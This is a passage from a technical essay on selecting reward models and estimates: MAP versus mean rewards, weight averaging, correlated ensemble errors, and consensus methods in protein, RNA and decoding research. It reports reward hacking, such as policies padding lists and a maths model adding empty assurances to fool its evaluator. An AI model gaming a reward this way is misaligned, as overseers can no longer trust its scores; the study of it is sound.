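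In the five-state case, averaging equally over only the rewards that fit the demonstrations gives about 0.09 for the first state and 0.67 for the last, and the best policy under that average always tries to move right. So Choi and Kim's objection applies to a mean that includes rewards the developer doesn't consider possible. A better model of the expert or a better prior would fix this, and a developer who can't provide either has some reason to prefer the MAP reward.

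Near-copies on the list can change the mean as well as the medoid. If the developer had treated the four rewards that favour b as one, the first reward on the list would have had a probability of 73 per cent after one demonstration, and the mean would have favoured a.

### What the experiments found

Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on larger grids, where the reward depended on the agent's region. They drew the true rewards from a normal distribution and gave both methods either that prior or a uniform one. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true reward weights and how much value its best policy lost.

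| Grid and number of regions | Prior | Distance, mean | Distance, MAP | Value lost, mean | Value lost, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24, 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32 × 32, 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32, 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 24 × 24, 36 | Normal | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
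| 24 × 24, 144 | Normal | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 | Normal | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32, 256 | Normal | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

With the normal prior, the MAP estimate was better than the mean on both measures, distance from the true weights and quality of the resulting policy, though often by little. With the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights every time, but the MAP reward led to the better policy in three cases out of four. Choi and Kim's statement that the MAP estimate was consistently better on both measures is therefore true only for the normal prior. The uniform-prior results also show that an estimate can be closer to the true weights and still lead to worse behaviour, which is another reason not to judge rewards by raw distance.

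The results with the normal prior look surprising because the mean should lead to the smallest average loss when the assumptions are right. The assumptions weren't quite right here, since the formula allows for mistakes but the simulated expert always followed the best policy. Some of the mean's losses may also come from an inaccurate estimate, because computing the mean required a long random search that took much more computing time to settle than the search for the MAP reward. Each figure is an average over only ten sets of demonstrations.

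A second experiment used a simulated car race. Both methods recovered the policy of a slow, careful driver. A fast driver took about 20 steps to reach the goal, while the policy from the MAP reward took 25 and the policy from the mean reward took 33. Both methods overestimated how much the driver valued speed for its own sake, and the mean did so slightly more.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) combines the two. The robot uses the best policy for the MAP reward, but it also draws many rewards from the posterior, calculates how much the policy would lose under each, and takes a high percentile of those losses. If that figure is too high for some state, the robot asks a person what to do there. In the example with actions a and b, a 95th-percentile check would reject both actions after one demonstration. The expert would have to choose a five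 times in a row before the chance that b is better fell below 5 per cent.

Kim and colleagues pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy, rather than the mean or MAP reward. They do this because the feasible set always includes useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere. They maximise a linear function over a polytope, so there is always a solution at a corner, far from the middle.

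They tested this on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Choi and Kim classify as MAP estimation with a uniform prior, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method treats frequent behaviour as good, which fails when most demonstrators share gaps in knowledge. The experiment doesn't include a mean reward, so it shows a weakness of the most probable reward under a poor model of the experts, but it doesn't show that a corner is better than the centre.

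### Averaging the weights

Neural networks allow a cheap approximation to the mean model. The developer averages the parameters, or weights, of several networks and runs the single network that results. This works when the networks are close enough together. If each one has weights θ₀ + δᵢ, where θ₀ is a shared starting point and δᵢ is a small change, its output is roughly

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · δᵢ.

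This is linear in δᵢ, so averaging the weights gives nearly the same output as averaging the models' outputs.

Averaging the weights of networks that started from different points can produce a useless model. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units calculates v₁·max(0, u₁x) + v₂·max(0, u₂x). With u = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), its output is always x. Swapping the two units gives u = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1) without changing the output. But the average of the two networks has only zero weights, so its output is always 0. Large networks have a vast number of such equivalent arrangements, and separate training runs will generally end up in different ones.

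Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) made the method popular with *Model Soups*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, an image model, with different training settings. The best single copy had an accuracy of 80.4 per cent on ImageNet, and the model made by averaging all 72 had 80.0 per cent. They also made a "greedy soup" by starting with the best-scoring copy and adding each of the others in turn, keeping it only if held-out accuracy didn't fall. This had an accuracy of 81.0 per cent. On five collections of less familiar images, the best single copy averaged 47.8 per cent, the greedy soup 50.8 per cent and the average of all the copies 51.5 per cent.

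So the centre was slightly worse than the best-scoring candidate on the familiar test but clearly better on unfamiliar images, where near-equal models differ most. The greedy soup combines the two approaches by using the score to decide which models to average. Averaging the outputs of all 72 models gave 81.2 per cent on ImageNet, a little better than the greedy soup, but required running every model.

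Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reward models in *WARM*. They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, averaged their weights and used the averaged model to train a policy to write summaries. Another language model compared the policy's summaries with those of a policy trained with a single reward model, and preferred the former in 79.4 per cent of comparisons. When the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an average of the models' outputs did. They argue that weight averaging keeps what the runs have in common and weakens what only one of them has learned.

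Developers have since adopted the method. Google used weight-averaged reward models as one source of reward in training its Gemma 3 models, according to their technical report (2025). For the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model released in late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI ran the last stage of training three times from the same checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting models. These reports show that the method is practical at scale, but they don't isolate its contribution to the finished models.

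The need for a common starting point limits which candidates' weights a developer can average. Reward models with different pretraining seeds offer the most variety, but their weights are the least likely to average well. A developer who wants to combine them has to average their outputs instead, which requires running every model.

Before using an averaged network, the developer should measure its loss on held-out data, because a loss much higher than the originals' means they were too far apart to average. The developer can also check whether the network's outputs are close to the mean of the originals' outputs. If they are, it shares the mean's weaknesses, including sensitivity to a single extreme reward and, for a policy that outputs steering positions, a tendency to drive into the pillar.

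## Whether the candidates share the same errors

Averaging reward models, picking the medoid and penalising disagreement all rely on agreement among the candidates as evidence that they are right. This is reasonable if the candidates make different mistakes, but if they make the same ones, five models that agree may be little better evidence than one.

### How much error averaging removes

Suppose each of k models gives a behaviour its true reward plus an error. Each error has variance s², and any two models' errors have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, which here means k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of r s². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so the error of the mean model has variance

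[k s² + k(k − 1) r s²] / k² = s²(r + (1 − r)/k).

When r is positive, each model's error can be split into a part shared by all the models, with variance r s², and a part unique to that model, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging shrinks the unique parts but not the shared part. The table gives the error variance of the mean model as a multiple of s².

| Correlation r | 5 models | 25 models | Limit as k grows |
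|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

With r = 0.8, the standard deviation of the mean model's error is 92 per cent of a single model's. Training another 20 models would only reduce it to 90 per cent, and the variance cannot fall below r s², however many models are trained.

The same formula gives an effective number of models, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is the number of independent models whose mean would be equally accurate. Five models with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models at that correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, or 1.25.

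### A shared error in the running example

Suppose all five reward models overrate y by 3 points, in addition to any errors of their own. Correcting this shared error would lower y's mean reward from 7.0 to 4.0, below z's 5.6, so the mean would favour z. But the developer doesn't know about the error, so the mean model still leads to y. So does the medoid, which is still C because adding the same amount to every model's reward for y doesn't change the distances between the models. If nobody compared anything like y with an alternative, the losses don't reveal the error either.

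Worst-case rules protect against shared errors less than they seem to. The pointwise worst case chooses w over y only because D gives y a reward of 4. Without D, the lowest reward for y is 7 and the rule picks y, although correcting the shared error would lower that 7 to 4, below w's 5. The uncertainty-weighted rule of Coste and colleagues subtracts a multiple of the variance, which a shared error doesn't change. With λ = 0.5, it values y at 5.6, but correcting the error would lower this to 2.6. Minimax regret puts the largest regret for y at 3 when it is really 6, so it picks y, but it would pick w if the rewards were corrected.

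The pointwise worst case guarantees that a behaviour's true reward is at least the lowest reward any candidate gives it, but only if one of the candidates is right. If the candidates share an error, they can all be wrong in the same direction. The shared error is not a reason to go back to A, because the best-scoring candidate also overrates y.

### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

How many errors reward models share depends on how early in training they diverge. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this in 2023 by training 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each pretraining seed. The pretraining seed determined the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text the model saw. The models came in three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The three tasks were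 summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article.

The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but they often chose differently among a policy's outputs. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same Reddit summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
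|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% |

A shared pretraining seed also hides errors. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks an average of 2.21 higher than a single random summary. The improvement was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. The same-seed models therefore revealed only about half as much of the exaggeration as the others did. Even 1.68 may be too high, since all the models learned from the same human comparisons.

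### What the ensembles gained

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined reward models in groups of five. With best-of-64 on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging the rewards from five models with the same pretraining seed raised this to 87.3 per cent, and using five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0 per cent. Taking the lowest of the five rewards, a more cautious rule, gave 88.3 per cent with different pretraining seeds, which was worse than averaging. On this task, cautious rules slightly beat the mean only with smaller reward models.

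Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the ensembles. The table shows results for the assistant task with the smallest reward models. Each figure is the average reward that a much larger reward model gave the trained policy. A lower KL weight lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| KL weight | Single reward model | Mean of five, same pretraining seed | Mean of five, different pretraining seeds |
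|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Reducing the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.05 made the policy worse with a single reward model but better with the more varied ensemble. At 0.025, all three policies were worse than at 0.05. So the varied ensemble delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it. When its members were larger, the varied ensemble did avoid over-optimization by this measure.

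The larger reward model that produced these figures was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it evaluated. Because it might share their errors, Eisenstein and colleagues also used a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. This second evaluation also showed that ensembles helped, but it showed more over-optimization. An evaluator that shares an ensemble's training data can therefore make the ensemble look safer than it is.

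### Reward hacks that every member missed

By inspecting the trained policies' outputs, Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that had earned high rewards from every member of an ensemble:

- The assistant wrote lists. About 8 per cent of the replies in the preference data were in list form, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the figure was roughly 50 per cent for the ensemble and for three of its members.
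- Reddit summaries became about twice as long.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled in length.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also left out numbers. A summary that says very little is unlikely to contradict the article.

People slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries and ones that copied more, and training greatly amplified both preferences. The lists are harder to explain, since people showed no preference for them in the data.

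Pretraining the reward models with different seeds did not prevent shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well for inputs near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ensembles also helped least on the news task, perhaps because all the models rewarded the same simple strategy.

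### Disagreement as a guide to error

If candidate models disagreed more where they were more often wrong, a developer could use their disagreement to choose which outputs people should label. Gleave and Irving tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Their algorithm repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled pairs of summaries and obtained a human label for the pair its reward models disagreed about most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model trained this way was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

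To measure each error, the researchers trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a smaller set of labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. Judged by the squared correlation, disagreement explained no more than 13 per cent of the variation in error.

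Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. Earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games had found that the same approach saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks. Gleave and Irving tested only summarisation, where random pairs may already be quite informative. Extrapolating the trend, they also suggest that thousands of members might give adequate estimates. Adding members makes the measure of disagreement more precise, but disagreement doesn't include the errors that all members share. The estimates could still be adequate if the members' individual and shared errors tend to be large on the same inputs.

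### The part of the error that a search exploits

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates the two kinds of error by treating the k models' errors on one answer as a point in k-dimensional space. Moving the point along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) changes every model's reward equally, so it changes the mean. Moving it at right angles to that direction makes the models disagree but leaves the mean unchanged.

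In the running example, suppose the true reward for y is 4. The five errors are then 3, 4, 3, 0 and 5. Their mean is 3, and their deviations from it are 0, 1, 0, −3 and 2. The average squared error is 11.8, which is the squared mean error of 9 plus the variance of 2.8. The developer can calculate the variance from the table of rewards but not the mean error, and only the mean error affects a policy that maximises the mean reward.

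When best-of-N uses the mean reward, the optimizer's curse means that the selected answer tends to have a large positive mean error. To limit the size of that error, Afrin and Shihab assume that the mean model's error has variance v and that extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution. The selected answer's error can't exceed the largest of the N errors. For any positive number t, the expected value of that largest error is at most

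(log N)/t + tv/2.

The smallest value of this expression is √(2v log N), so the ensemble overstates the selected answer's reward by at most that much on average. The selected answer scored at least as high as the truly best of the N answers, so it can be worse than the best answer only by the amount its error exceeds the best answer's error. The expected loss of quality is therefore at most 2√(2v log N).

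With s = 1 and N = 16, the limit on the overstatement is 2.35 for a single model. It falls to 1.05 for the mean of five models with independent errors, but only to 2.16 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Raising N to 256 doubles log N and so increases each limit by 41 per cent.

These upper limits are often quite loose. In 120 simulated settings with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of the limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12 per cent.

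The guarantee also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centred on zero and keep the same limit on extreme values, whatever the search has found. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition. If lists earn high rewards, the policy will produce more of them, and its errors will then be mostly positive. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for best-of-N than for training a policy.

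Afrin and Shihab also tested five public reward models from three families on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. Selecting answers by the five models' mean score gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single reward model did on average (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). Using the minimum score or penalising disagreement between the models was not reliably better. The test is weak evidence about stronger systems, because only 3 per cent of the answers were correct and most problems had no correct answer among the 32.

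### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Under the assumptions of the correlation formula, if the models have no different constant offsets, the expected variance of their rewards for one answer is

s²(1 − r)(k − 1)/k.

Adding this to the variance of the mean model's error gives exactly s². Disagreement therefore measures only part of the total, which the developer doesn't know.

For example, five models with s² = 1 and r = 0.8 have an expected disagreement of 0.16, and so do five models with s² = 0.2 and r = 0. But the variance of the mean model's error is 0.84 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, a factor of 21.

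Afrin and Shihab prove a more general result without these assumptions about variance. For any function h that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero, raising each answer's true quality by h and lowering every model's error on it by h would leave all the scores unchanged. Any statistic calculated from the scores, such as a correlation matrix, a medoid or a measure of disagreement, would also be unchanged. For example, the rewards 7, 8, 7, 4 and 9 for y are consistent with a true reward of 7 or 4.

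A developer can overcome this only with information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise. Some statistical methods make such an assumption and estimate shared errors from the scores alone, but their estimates are only as good as the assumption.

### Models from different developers

Models from different developers can still make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models would never raise that number above 2.6.

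All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent that Kohli calculates for independent judges. Some of these errors may be less serious than they sound. A third of the pairs came from those on which the 100 people disagreed most, so many people could have chosen the "wrong" answer there too.

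More accurate models can be more alike in their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even those from different companies. A developer who keeps only the most accurate candidates may therefore end up with a less varied set.

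Models also share errors in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet on 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the models did differ in which questions they answered correctly.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from three developers on 568 questions. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The figures for the models probably overstate their shared flaws, because even excellent forecasters all miss in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

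### Evidence from outside the ensemble

An easy first check is to compare the policy's outputs with the preference data on features such as length, format and copying. Eisenstein and colleagues identified the five reward hacks this way. A large difference shows where the reward models are extrapolating and what people should look at, but it doesn't prove that the outputs are worse.

Fresh human comparisons can then measure the error. If y had a true reward of 4 and the mean rewards for the other behaviours were right, people would prefer y to z only 17 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, whereas the mean model predicts 80 per cent. In 20 comparisons, people would choose y three or four times, rather than the predicted figure of about 16. The developer should collect these comparisons on the outputs that the policy now favours, including those on which all the reward models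 agree, because testing only disputed outputs would miss a shared error.

Even a small amount of outside information can make a large difference during training. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on school mathematics by asking an evaluator model whether each answer was correct and giving a higher reward when the evaluator gave "yes" a higher probability. Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The language model had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that the answer must be correct.

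Averaging four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. When Rentschler and Roberts instead gave the evaluator the true answer for 10 per cent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1 per cent it declined only slightly. Mathematics suits this method because the true answers are unambiguous, and a trick that works on unlabelled problems visibly fails on labelled ones. A few human judgements of an essay's quality would be less effective at preventing such tricks.

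A differently trained model can also serve as an outside check, but its own errors complicate the measurement. If the developer measures five reward models against one noisy judge, the judge's error enters all five measurements equally and cannot be distinguished from an error that the five share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges. The developer measures the ensemble's error against each judge, subtracts each set's mean, multiplies the two sets answer by answer and averages the products. If the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, the judges' errors cancel out on average, leaving the true variance of the ensemble's error.

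In a simulation where that variance was 0.625, estimates from a single judge rose from 0.87 to 1.63 as its noise increased, while estimates from two judges stayed near 0.62. Real judges may not be independent, though. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which suggests that at least one of them was a poor guide to quality there. Pairing a learned judge with an exact check, such as running a program's tests, is easier to defend than pairing two learned judges. Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers and calculate that a useful formal guarantee for the estimate would need about 100,000.

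As with held-out alignment tests, the developer should keep some of the outside evidence out of training.

Human labels can contain shared errors too. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which researchers collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The researchers blamed labellers who were short of time and preferred copied text because they could check its accuracy quickly. Any reward model trained on those comparisons would tend to learn the same preference, whatever its seed, and more labels collected in the same way would confirm it. To detect this kind of error, the developer has to change how people judge the outputs, for example by giving them more time or asking them separately whether a summary covers the main points.

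## Trials of best score against consensus where the truth was known

In some fields, researchers can test whether consensus is a better guide than the score. Biologists have measured the shapes of many proteins and RNA molecules, and mathematics problems come with answer keys. A researcher can generate many candidates, pick one by score and another by consensus, and check both against the known answer.

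Most of these trials involved choosing among structures or answers rather than trained models, so their results apply only partly to model selection. The main similarity is that the score is an imperfect proxy for the goal. The true structure should have the lowest energy and the correct answer the highest reward, but the formulas and models that compute these scores often rank the candidates incorrectly.

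Choosing a reward model differs from choosing a protein structure in important ways. A biologist usually has hundreds of candidate structures and a natural way to measure the distance between them, while a developer may have only five reward models and no obvious way to measure the distance between them. Also, nobody trains a policy against a protein structure, so a bad choice can't lead to over-optimization.

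### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, its native structure. The traditional way to predict this shape is to generate many candidates, compute an energy for each and keep the one with the lowest. In *Clustering of low-energy conformations near the native structures of small proteins*, Shortle, Simons and Baker (1998) instead picked the candidate with the most others within 4 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). They measured the distance between two shapes as the root-mean-square distance between matching carbon atoms. Their rule is much like taking the medoid of the largest cluster, because candidates further away don't affect the count.

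The trial used 12 sets of candidates for 10 small proteins. Eight of the sets each contained the 1,000 lowest-energy shapes out of 200,000 for one protein. These shapes all had the correct helices and strands and differed only in the angles between them. The other four sets each contained 500 shapes assembled from fragments of other proteins, which is closer to a real prediction problem. The table shows distances from the native structure in ångströms.

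| Protein | Cluster centre | Lowest energy | Average candidate | Rank of cluster centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cro repressor | 4.7 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 44 of 1,000 |
| Ribosomal protein fragment | 1.7 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 2 of 1,000 |
| 434 repressor | 3.3 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 12 of 1,000 |
| Calbindin | 1.7 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Scorpion neurotoxin | 8.1 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 417 of 1,000 |
| Trypsin inhibitor | 2.5 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 10 of 1,000 |
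| Ubiquitin | 2.0 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 3 of 1,000 |
| Iron–sulphur protein | 3.1 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 13 of 1,000 |
| Protein A (fragments) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 193 of 500 |
| Homeodomain (fragments) | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 17 of 500 |
| Cro repressor (fragments) | 4.4 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 3 of 500 |
| Calbindin (fragments) | 6.5 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 82 of 500 |

The cluster centre, which was the consensus choice, was closer to the native structure than the lowest-energy candidate in 9 of the 12 sets. In those nine, it was among the closest 5 per cent of all candidates. Averaged over the 12 sets, the lowest-energy candidate was closer to the native structure than a typical candidate (5.5 Å against 8.3 Å), and the cluster centre was closer still (3.8 Å).

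With only twelve sets, the cluster centre would win nine or more about 7 per cent of the time even if the two rules were equally good. The result also depends on what counts as a neighbour. The cluster centre wins eight sets with a limit of 5 Å and seven with a limit of 6 Å.

### Why clustering can work with a flawed energy function

Shortle and colleagues suggest that the native structure lies in a deep, narrow well at the centre of a broad, shallow basin. The depth of the well depends on details such as hydrogen bonds and electric forces, which their energy function measured poorly. The basin exists mainly because a protein's water-repelling parts tend to end up on the inside, an effect the function captured better. A protein near its native structure can bend quite far without exposing these parts, so many neighbouring structures also have low energies. A wrong structure that happens to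 score well has fewer low-energy neighbours.

An invented example shows how this helps. Suppose the possible shapes fall into 200 regions with 1,000 candidates each. The energy filter keeps 5 per cent of the candidates in the native region and 0.5 per cent of those elsewhere. About 50 candidates survive in the native region and about five in each of the other 199, which together hold about 995. If the energy can't rank the survivors any further, the one with the lowest energy has only about a 5 per cent chance of coming from the native region. But the native region has by far the largest group of survivors, since the next largest probably has only about a dozen.

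Shortle and colleagues also describe their method as signal averaging. Each low-energy shape is a noisy estimate of the native structure, and the most common shape is more reliable than the best-scoring one.

Choosing by consensus only works if the score contains some information. As a check, the 1,000 most compact shapes for each of eight proteins were clustered, instead of the 1,000 with the lowest energies. For five of the proteins, the cluster centre was no closer to the native structure than an average candidate. Agreement among candidates was a much better guide after filtering by energy had removed most of the bad ones.

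### Where clustering fails

Clustering failed worst on the scorpion neurotoxin, where the lowest-energy candidate was 2.1 Å from the native structure and the cluster centre was 8.1 Å away. Four chemical bonds between distant parts of the chain hold this protein in a very irregular shape, so it may not have the broad basin that the method relies on. The candidates for protein A were too similar for clustering to help much. The largest cluster contained 410 of the 500, and its centre was only slightly closer to the native structure than the average candidate.

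The size of the largest cluster didn't indicate which choices to trust. It had 18 members for the neurotoxin and 22 for the trypsin inhibitor, where the cluster centre was excellent. For the cro repressor built from fragments, a cluster of only 16 led to the third-best candidate.

Even when the largest cluster is in the right place, its centre may not be the best choice. Perez, Roy and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting representative structures from protein conformational ensembles*, found that the structure nearest the centre was not necessarily the best representative of its cluster. Two simple averaging methods produced better representatives, but systematic errors in the candidates seemed to limit the improvement, because averaging can't remove a mistake that most candidates share. The same is true of correlated errors among reward models.

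The energy filter can also discard the right candidates before clustering begins. Zaman, Kamranfar and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Ensembles of Protein Tertiary Structures Generated De Novo via Clustering*, report that keeping only structures below an energy threshold did a poor job of retaining those close to the native one. They instead clustered all the structures by shape and kept some from each cluster, leaving the final choice to a later step. A developer would make the equivalent mistake by setting the tolerance for the near-equal set so tightly that it excludes the best model.

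### RNA structures

An RNA molecule folds as its bases pair up, so a prediction is a list of pairs. For decades, the standard prediction was the structure with the minimum free energy. Under the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use to describe molecules at a fixed temperature, a structure S with energy E(S) has a probability proportional to

exp(−E(S) / RT),

where R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. The minimum-energy structure is therefore also the most probable one, or MAP estimate. At body temperature, a structure with an energy 1 kilocalorie per mole higher is about a fifth as probable. A few dozen such structures can together be much more probable than the minimum-energy one.

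In *RNA secondary structure prediction by centroids in a Boltzmann weighted ensemble* (2005), Ding, Chan and Lawrence proposed replacing the minimum-energy structure with the centroid of the weighted ensemble of possible structures, which includes every pair that is more likely than not. On diverse types of RNA, the centroid had 30.0 per cent fewer errors than the minimum-energy structure, measured by positive predictive value, the share of predicted pairs that are real. For example, if 40 per cent of the pairs in the minimum-energy structure were false, this reduction would lower the figure to 28 per cent.

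*Computing the Partition Function for Kinetically Trapped RNA Secondary Structures* gives an explanation similar to the one for proteins. The low-energy structures together contain a strong signal, and a method that uses only the minimum-energy structure ignores it. The paper also describes earlier work on a related rule, maximum expected accuracy, which chooses the structure expected to have the most accurate base pairs. In that work, the structures chosen by this rule were closer to the known ones than the minimum-energy structures were.

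*Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* shows that centroid estimators suit accuracy measures based on counting pairs, so the choice of measure favours the consensus here.

### A larger RNA comparison

A later test found a less consistent advantage. Hajiaghayi, Condon and Hoos (2012), in *Analysis of energy-based algorithms for RNA secondary structure prediction*, compared the methods on more than 2,000 RNA molecules, using four sets of energy parameters. They scored the methods by F-measure, which combines the share of predicted pairs that are real with the share of real pairs that the method found. A method therefore can't score well by predicting only a few safe pairs.

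The minimum-energy rule was significantly better than maximum expected accuracy with two parameter sets and significantly worse with a third. With the fourth set, which gave both rules their best results, they scored 0.686 and 0.680, a difference that was not significant. Which rule did better therefore depended on the energy parameters. Both rules use the same energies, so errors in the parameters also distort the pair probabilities used to form the consensus.

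A generalised centroid method did best overall, with a score of 0.711. It can give more weight to finding real pairs than to avoiding false ones. Suppose including a real pair is worth γ points and leaving out a false one is worth 1. The method should then include a pair with probability p when γp is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when

p > 1 / (1 + γ).

With γ = 1 the threshold is one half, as for the ordinary centroid, and with γ = 3 it is a quarter. The winning method chose γ automatically for each molecule, so part of its advantage may come from balancing the two kinds of error better rather than from being more central.

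Hajiaghayi and colleagues also show that a class of 89 molecules used by earlier researchers was too small a test to compare the rules. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a method's average accuracy was about 8 percentage points wide on that class, compared with about 2 points on the large datasets.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A language model can write many different outputs for the same prompt, and decoding is the step that settles on one. MAP decoding looks for the most probable output. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks for the output that is most similar, on average, to the others the model might have written. As Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, describe it, the system samples n outputs and picks the output y that maximises

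(1/n) Σ u(y, y′),

where the sum is over all the samples y′, and u is a utility between 0 and 1 that measures how good y would be if y′ were the right output. If the utility is symmetric and the distance between two outputs is 1 − u, the chosen output is the medoid of the samples.

Suppose a system translates an ambiguous sentence ten times. Three translations are identical and give the sentence one meaning, while the other seven give it a second meaning, each in different words. Let the utility u be 1 for identical translations, 0.8 for different wordings of the same meaning and 0.1 for different meanings. The repeated translation has an average utility of (3 × 1 + 7 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.37, and each of the other seven has (1 + 6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.61. MBR decoding therefore picks one of the seven, even though the repeated translation is the most frequent output.

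Many experiments have found that MBR decoding works better than MAP decoding, and Ichihara and colleagues set out to explain why. They assume that the utility is the inner product of two lists of d numbers, one describing each output, with d at least 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen output's expected utility, judged against what people would write, then falls short of the best possible by at most

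3√(log(1/δ) / n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's outputs and what people would write, a measure of how much the outputs would have to change to match. More samples shrink the first two terms but not W. If the model consistently misreads a sentence, agreement among its samples won't correct the error.

For MAP decoding, the corresponding limit is

6√(log(1/δ) / n) + 2W.

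The limit for MBR decoding is lower once the number of samples, n, exceeds 144·d·log d / log(1/δ). For 90 per cent confidence, this threshold is about 350 samples when d is 4, as in Ichihara and colleagues' simulations. It rises to about 320,000 when each output is represented by 768 numbers (d = 768), a common size. With 500 samples and d = 768, the limit for MBR decoding is above 5, which is useless because the utility can't exceed 1.

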